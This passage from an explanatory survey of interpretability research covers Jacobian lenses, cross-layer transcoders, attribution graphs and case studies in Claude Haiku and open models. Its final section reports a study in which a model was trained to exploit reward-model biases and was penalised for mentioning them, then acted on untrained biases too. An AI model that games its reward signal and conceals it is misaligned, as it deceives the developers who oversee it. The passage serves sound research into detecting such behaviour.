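Swapping "spider" and "ant" in an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" gives it 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. On the web-spinning question, this changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the bridge entity made the answer that matches the new entity the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

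This would be misleading if the direction for "ant" already contained some of "6", because the swap would then insert the answer directly. In that case, swapping the bridge entity should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap typically took effect about 17% earlier than the answer swap, as expected if the model uses the bridge entity to find the answer.

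The researchers also built a separate representation of each bridge entity by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. The part they rebuilt from 25 lens directions explained about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer on 28%, or 6% when they kept the bridge entity's lens directions at their original values. The J-lens therefore seems to capture most of what the model uses for the next step, even though it misses most of the activation.

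*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, considers another alternative to a true chain. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without ever identifying France. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well in the middle layers. In Anthropic's tests, swapping the bridge entity, such as France, worked much better there. But when the reviewer's team repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The reviewer still finds the evidence for intermediate steps convincing overall. Claude's use of a true chain on most of these prompts does not mean that every model uses one on every question.

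The success of a swap also depends on the kind of concept. Gurnee and colleagues swapped words that appeared in one-step questions, such as the country in a question about its capital. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. A failed swap could therefore mean that the model doesn't use the concept, or that the lens has found the wrong direction for it.

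### Newer versions of the lens

Gurnee and colleagues found little they could interpret in the first third of the layers. *R-lens* suggests that this is partly a fault in their method, the J-lens. The R-lens changes the backward calculation through normalisation and the MLPs so that fewer errors build up by the early layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. Ablating the R-lens direction for the bridge entity also reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens direction in nearly all the models tested. This matters for the layer-order explanation because a bridge entity that appears earlier leaves more layers for finding the second fact.

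Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine this change with others in the J++ lens. The original J-lens weights all token positions equally, including some with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. It also filters out words that appear without good reason. In their tests, it showed intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, but they describe the work as preliminary.

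These lenses may not work well on small models. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. The replication used at most 150 text sequences, but this probably doesn't explain the failure, because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5. More likely, the two tests measured different things. The J-lens predicts the model's output worse than the logit lens in Sonnet too, because it is meant to find the concepts that come before the answer. Model size may also matter, since the R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models tested.

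The standard J-lens can identify only single-token concepts, so it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". The outside review points out a more basic limit, which is that a lens shows which concepts a model holds but not how the model computes one from another. Researchers trace those connections with attribution graphs, such as the well-known one that goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

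## How an attribution graph is built and read

The Dallas graph explains a single prediction, the token "Austin" after a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Such a graph requires units that a person can name and a measure of how much each unit contributes to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that provides both. They developed it at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

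The method starts from the model's own prediction and works backwards, so it needs no corrupted prompt. But its readable units come from a trained stand-in for the model. A graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test on the model itself.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

MLPs are the hardest part of a transformer to trace through. Their neurons are often polysemantic, and each neuron's nonlinear function makes the effect of one input depend on all the others. A transcoder replaces an MLP with sparsely active features trained to reproduce its output. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, leave the original MLP between one layer's features and the next.

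A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. At each token position, the activations of the features at layer ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream and each row of the encoder matrix W_enc,ℓ is the direction that one feature responds to. JumpReLU turns anything below a learned threshold into zero and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.8 becomes 0 and an input of 1.3 stays 1.3.

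The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimises the sum of two terms, where y_ℓ is the MLP's true output and *i* runs over all the features:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity penalty = λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

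The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. If c · ‖W_dec,i‖ is 1, a feature with an activation of 3 adds 0.995λ to the penalty, and one with an activation of 6 adds 1.000λ. Using one feature strongly therefore adds about half as much as using two moderately. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because the CLT could otherwise lower it by shrinking every activation and lengthening those vectors to match.

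The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The CLT therefore captures less of what happens in the larger model.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can each write to many layers, which keeps graphs short. The model completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". A graph of this prompt built from per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduces these to features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the answer is 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

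In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce each other across layers. The simpler CLT graph doesn't show this, so it is less accurate if the original model works that way too.

### A stand-in for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on varied text, using only tokens that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so the errors accumulate.

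A stand-in that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

- how much attention each head gives to each token position
- the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream (these steps rescale the stream before a layer reads it)
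- the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction of it

They then hold the attention patterns and the divisors fixed and add each difference back as a constant. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer by the same steps, a property called mechanistic faithfulness.

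Freezing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "Dallas", where a feature writes 10 units in a direction that the head copies unchanged. The head then adds 6 units at the final position, or 12 if the feature writes 20. In the original model, doubling the feature might not double its effect, because the stronger signal might also change the 0.6 and the larger residual stream would change the normalization divisor. With both held fixed and the MLPs replaced, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. However, because attention is frozen, the graph cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

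### Edges that add up

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the features active at each token position, the error nodes, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Each error node represents one of the differences that the researchers added back. It can have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for that difference.

The weight of an edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

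A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is a "virtual weight". No single number in the original model corresponds to this weight. It covers every route from what the source writes to what the target reads, either straight along the residual stream or through frozen attention heads:

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} e_t

Here d_{s,ℓ} is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder direction, and J_{ℓ→t} is a Jacobian describing how a change at layer ℓ affects the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. This Jacobian comes from the prompt under study, whereas the Jacobian lens averages such matrices over many texts.

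Freezing the nonlinearities in the local replacement model makes the relationship between two features linear, so the edge weights are exact (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). EAP also assumes linearity, but only as an approximation. In the local replacement model, a single backward pass from a target gives the weights of all its incoming edges.

Linearity also means that a feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is simply the sum of its incoming edges. In a simplified Dallas graph with invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature, which raises the logit of "Austin", might have three:

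| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Error node | – | – | −1.0 |

The pre-activation is 2.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 3.0. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active with a value of 3.0. Without the Texas edge, the sum would be 0.5, below the threshold, and the activation would fall to 0. Removing an edge of 2.5 would therefore reduce the activation by 3.0. The edges account exactly for a feature's value, but they do not always predict the effect of a large change to an input.

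Part of each virtual weight, the direct path along the residual stream, is the same on every prompt. In principle, researchers could use these parts to map the connections across the whole replacement model, but millions of features share the stream, and many large weights connect features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many had no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how strongly the two features are active together made the list much easier to interpret, though this can hide connections through which one feature keeps another inactive.

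### Influence through longer routes

An edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another. In the Dallas example, the token "Dallas" may have no direct edge to the answer and still be the main reason for it. To measure total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum for all edges into the same target. The edges into each node then add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total influence of every node on every other is

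B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the routes with one step, A² those with two, and so on. The strength of a route is the product of the shares along it. The formula on the right is the matrix version of the rule that a + a² + a³ + … equals 1/(1 − a) − 1.

In the rest of the small graph, the "Austin" logit receives 6 from "say Austin" and 2 from "Texas". The "Texas" feature receives all its input from the token "Dallas", and the "say a capital" feature receives all its input from the token "capital".

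| Target | Shares of its input |
|---|---|
| "Austin" logit | 0.75 from "say Austin", 0.25 from "Texas" |
| "say Austin" | 0.5 from "Texas", 0.3 from "say a capital", 0.2 from the error node |
| "Texas" | 1 from the token "Dallas" |
| "say a capital" | 1 from the token "capital" |

"Texas" influences the answer by two routes. The direct route has a strength of 0.25 and the route through "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so the total influence of "Texas" is 0.625. "Dallas" also has an influence of 0.625, because it supplies all the input to "Texas". The influence of "say a capital" is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, and that of the error node is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

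These scores ignore the signs of edges. The error node's edge to "say Austin" was negative, so the node worked against the answer, but its influence score is the same as if it had helped. When the graph includes several possible next tokens, the researchers average the influence on their logits, weighted by each token's probability.

### How much of a graph is explained

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on readable nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In the small graph, the tokens "Dallas" and "capital" contribute 0.625 + 0.225 = 0.85 and the error node contributes 0.15, so the score is 0.85.

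The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or features, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. Only "say Austin" has unexplained input here. With the logit weighted at 1, the score is

(1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 1 + 0.225 × 1) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.625 + 0.225) = 0.94

The completeness score counts a partly explained node in proportion to how much of its input is explained, while the replacement score falls further with each step that receives input from an error node. In a chain of four steps where each node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.8⁴ = 0.41.

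This explains most of the difference between the two types of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one typical prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone".

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types explain single steps about equally well, but the per-layer graph needs more steps. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length from the Copenhagen prompt gives 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer graph and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the other, both close to the actual replacement scores. The calculation is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

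Matching the model's output more closely doesn't always produce a better graph. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a 2025 post by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several organisations, describes training GPT-2 transcoders further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's. The difference between the predictions (measured by KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Neither graph score measures mechanistic faithfulness, because both describe only the replacement model.

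### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so pruning keeps only the nodes and edges that matter most to the output. The default procedure ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top-ranked ones whose combined influence is at most 80% of the total. It then does the same for the remaining edges with a limit of 98%. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

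The choice of limit balances detail against readability. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The scores below count pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

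The default leaves few enough nodes for a person to examine each one, but about 30% of the weighted input to those nodes is unexplained. Pruning can also remove an essential step. In the small Dallas graph, the 80% limit would keep "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" but remove "say a capital". The remaining graph would not explain why the answer is a capital and not some other city in Texas. A real graph spreads each step over more nodes, so pruning is less likely to remove a whole step.

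Researchers can also get a small graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey and colleagues report that it works best to combine this with pruning, by training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs and then pruning the rest.

### Labels and supernodes

The calculation yields numbered features, and a person has to work out what each one represents. The main evidence is the texts that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers. The easiest features to label are in the early layers, where many respond to a particular word, and in the late layers, where many promote a particular word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and researchers may also have to look at what they connect to.

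Labels can be wrong even when they seem obvious. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that was active just before numbers ending in 5 and took it to represent any sum ending in 5. Addition, unlike most topics, allows an exhaustive check. When they tested the feature on all pairs of numbers up to 99, they found that it responds specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

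A graph usually contains several features that play the same role. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore group them into a supernode, a set of nodes that they treat as one.

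Grouping the features into supernodes makes the graph easy to follow. The supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate supernodes that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions. These feed into the "say DAG" supernode, which raises the logit of the answer. Other features activate when the text is inside an acronym.

Grouping features into supernodes is a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. More recent work, such as *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), uses language models for grouping and labelling.

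Supernodes are needed partly because a large CLT divides concepts so finely. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because each "say during" feature covered only some contexts. Matching supernodes from two prompts may therefore contain different features.

### Testing a graph by steering

To test a graph, researchers change the activity of a supernode in the original model and check whether later supernodes and the answer change as the graph predicts. Because CLT features write to many layers, this intervention can apply the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 2 units to the MLP output at layer 2 and 3 units to the MLP output at layer 3, and the original layer 3 produces its 3 units in response to the 2 from layer 2. If a researcher adds both amounts while the model runs, layer 3 will end up with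 6 units, because it produces 3 in response to the addition at layer 2 and the researcher adds another 3.

Constrained patching avoids this double counting. The researcher chooses a range of layers, calculates what each MLP in that range would output if the feature had its new activation, and fixes the MLP outputs at those values. The later layers respond as usual, except that attention patterns keep their original values. The drawback is that features inside the range can't pass on the effects of the change. Iterative patching instead recalculates those features layer by layer, which captures more of the effect but can let errors build up.

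Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of the answer. Suppressing A will almost always suppress B, because the direct effect of A on B is linear and attention is frozen. A stronger test of the graph is whether C and the answer also change.

In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original activation. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its initial. A supernode that promotes "DA" became weaker when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". They also tested "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the graph has one path from the word "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing the supernode for either one greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other supernode, as expected from parallel paths.

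These tests favour the graph in two ways. To change the answer, the researchers often had to push features well below zero, and suppressing the supernode for the letter A had a clear effect only at −5 times its original activation. They also chose, for each supernode, the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the answer. A successful test shows that the features can influence the answer in the predicted direction, but not that the edge weights are accurate.

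A broader test on 20 prompts gives some support for the weights. The researchers ablated each feature in turn and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. Influence is therefore a good guide to which effects are large, at least over the few layers where the researchers fixed the MLP outputs.

The Dallas graph has been a standard test case for other models. Hanna and colleagues built one for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, and found features for Texas between Dallas and the answer. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4. They also took features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland and set them to 10 times their usual activation. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

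This result alone does not prove that the model looks up a state's capital, because California features might also promote "Sacramento" directly. A second experiment, in which Lin (2025) suppressed one step at a time, makes that explanation less likely (*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, without the Texas step and "Texas" without the capital step. The two steps seem to contribute separate information, one about the state and the other about the kind of answer to give.

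### Open tools

Ameisen and colleagues worked with models and transcoders that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built it with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. The Python library, circuit-tracer, calculates and prunes graphs, displays them for labelling and grouping, and runs steering experiments. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability.

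The library needs trained transcoders for every MLP in a model, so its coverage depends on which ones researchers have released. It began with Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. The package page, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, and the release notes, Decode Research's *Releases*, now list these:

| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
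| Llama-3 Instruct | 8 billion | Per-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |

Most of the larger models have only per-layer transcoders, so their graphs tend to have longer paths, which is a disadvantage. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally gave better replacement scores, even with the same number of parameters, but that per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders to study Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

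Since February 2026, circuit-tracer can also trace back from the difference between two logits. The graph then shows what favours one answer over another, as patching does with the same metric. Until January 2026, a bug inflated the error nodes for transcoders with an extra linear connection. This affected some graphs of Llama-3.2 1B and Gemma-3, so anyone using older graphs may want to check how they were made.

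Neuronpedia runs circuit-tracer in a web browser, so users don't need programming skills or their own hardware. They can generate graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B, group features into supernodes, and share the results. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a newer type of graph for Qwen3-1.7B that adds nodes for attention and shows which features cause a head to attend to a position.

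EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has written a separate library called Attribute for building graphs from CLTs. The group also offers clt-training, which trains CLTs on relatively few GPUs by computing the model's activations as needed instead of storing them. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) combines training, automatic labelling and graph-building in one package. Its CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than Anthropic's scores on the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer CLTs are better.

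## Attribution-graph case studies of reasoning, planning and bias

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known findings from attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, so newer models may work differently. For each behaviour, they built a graph for one prompt and tested it by steering.

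The researchers call these cases existence proofs. A successful case shows that a mechanism operates on that prompt, but not how common the mechanism is. The cases are also a biased sample, because the researchers wrote up their successes and the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they tried to choose each case before running its interventions, which makes it less likely that they picked cases because the interventions worked.

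### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features then raise the logit of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features.

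The graph also contains a shortcut, in which the Dallas features promote "Austin" without going through the Texas features. Haiku therefore seems to both chain two facts and rely on a learned association on the same prompt.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features almost unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The changed answers are the best evidence here, because the intervention method guarantees some of the changes in other features.

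To test the Texas step, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features in the same role. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked but sometimes took a stronger edit. The California features probably don't just promote "Sacramento" directly, because Haiku gave non-capital answers when the "say a capital" features were suppressed.

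This case has replicated well in open models, including Gemma-2 2B. Hanna and colleagues also replicated one of the multilingual cases. When they suppressed Gemma's features for Spanish, the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a transcoder, using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. The researchers found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into six groups that match the ones in Haiku. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, produced the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital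 to the state.

These neurons are part of the original model, so the Texas step can't be an artefact of training a transcoder. The close match between the groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew what Haiku's graph looked like and the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of those with high scores.

### Planning a rhyme

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" shows important features at the line break, before the second line begins. There, features for the rhyming sound of "it" activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later help to produce the word at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before selecting a word that both rhymes and makes sense.

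The researchers tested this by suppressing both candidates and activating a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word when they did it at the line break, but not at other tokens.

The planned word also influences the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features that usually precede comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model choose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

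In a broader test, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the edit overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a sensible line ending in the chosen word.

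The 70% figure measures how well these features can control a line, not how often Haiku plans one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may sometimes improvise.

### Later tests of planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must represent a word internally in a way that causes it to produce that word later, which they call forward planning. The representation must also shape the words in between so that the planned word fits, which they call backward planning. Reading a future word from the activations is not enough to show planning, because a model that only ever wrote "0, 2, 4, 6" would have very predictable future tokens without planning anything.

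In their simplest test, the model had to choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a".

The graphs contained features for "accountant" that activated features for the right article. Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when the researchers stopped the other features from responding. The "accountant" features therefore affect the article largely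 through later features, as expected if the model uses the planned noun to choose the article.

In couplets, by contrast, Qwen-3 14B produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time but seems to begin most second lines with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that signal an approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyming sound.

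The researchers steered the features for that sound towards a different rhyme, and the larger models ended the line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then had the model finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered line led up to that rhyme no better than the original did. A few graphs did show planning over short phrases, such as a "say night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

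*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested larger models by patching activations between couplets with different rhymes. In Gemma-3 27B, patching the last word of the first line in early layers switched the second line to the other rhyme, but this was much less effective after about layer 30. Patching the line break then became effective, and at layer 33 it switched the rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90% of this effect.

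In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, and the models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. A probe could still predict the coming rhyme from both models' activations at the line break, which is another case of information that is present but apparently unused.

The Gemma result resembles the one in Haiku but is weaker evidence of planning. It comes from five pairs of prompts, with success rates ranging from 40% to 90% across pairs. The patch also changes the rhyming sound, but this doesn't show that Gemma has already chosen a word or adapts the line to reach it. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma uses the line break and the 70-billion-parameter Llama does not.

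### An unstated diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps in medical reasoning. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku answered "visual disturbances", and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention.

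In the graph, features for the patient's condition activate features for pre-eclampsia. Pregnancy contributes the most, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activate features for its other symptoms, including the two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, are active too.

Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features weakened the features for its symptoms and made decreased appetite the model's top choice of symptom to ask about. Decreased appetite is common in gallbladder disease, the main alternative diagnosis, so this change is good evidence that an unstated diagnosis had influenced the original answer.

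This was a textbook case, and the researchers found less tidy reasoning in others. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the breathlessness and the swelling. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also promoted the answer, though they received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain is sensible because it helps distinguish the two conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared their likelihoods.

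### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it has no record of him. When the same model continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". Guessing is reasonable when continuing a document, but developers train chat assistants not to make up answers. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out what stops the assistant from guessing.

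On the chat prompt, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a stronger path leads to the apology through a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also push the model towards declining.

The researchers then asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model output "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model output apparently random sports, including chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

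This circuit can misfire and lead the model to invent answers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several features for known people and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model seems to have learned to recognise his name without learning which papers he wrote. When the researchers strongly suppressed the recognition features, the model eventually declined to answer.

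The reverse happened with Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Haiku responded that it could not confidently name a paper by him, but it invented one when the researchers activated the known-answer features.

Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities that influence whether a model answers. The graphs partly explain how such features interact. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, although the graph suggests that it should help. Many of the other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. The circuit also explains only one kind of error. If a model had learned a false fact about Karpathy, it could give a wrong answer even if these features worked correctly.

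### A model trained to exploit biases

The bias case involves reward models, which developers use to score a language model's responses during training. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to exploit flaws in these scores. They first trained it on invented documents about a study that found reward models were biased, for example towards recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of the biases in the documents and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases that this second stage did not cover.

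Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder for this model and found a feature that represents the reward-model biases. In ordinary documents, it is active almost only where the text discusses the invented study or one of its biases. But it was active on all 100 short questions and requests tested in chat format. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related were active on 19% to 100% of the prompts with the chat format and at most 3% without it. Training had apparently linked the idea of these biases to the assistant role itself.

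The researchers then suppressed these features on three prompts.

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normally | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Urging the user to call 911 after listing law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after listing law schools | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient | Yes | Top answer | Top answer becomes "vegetables" |

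The results for the two untrained behaviours are the most informative because they suggest that the model had learned both a set of separate habits and a general tendency to please reward models, which the same features support across topics.

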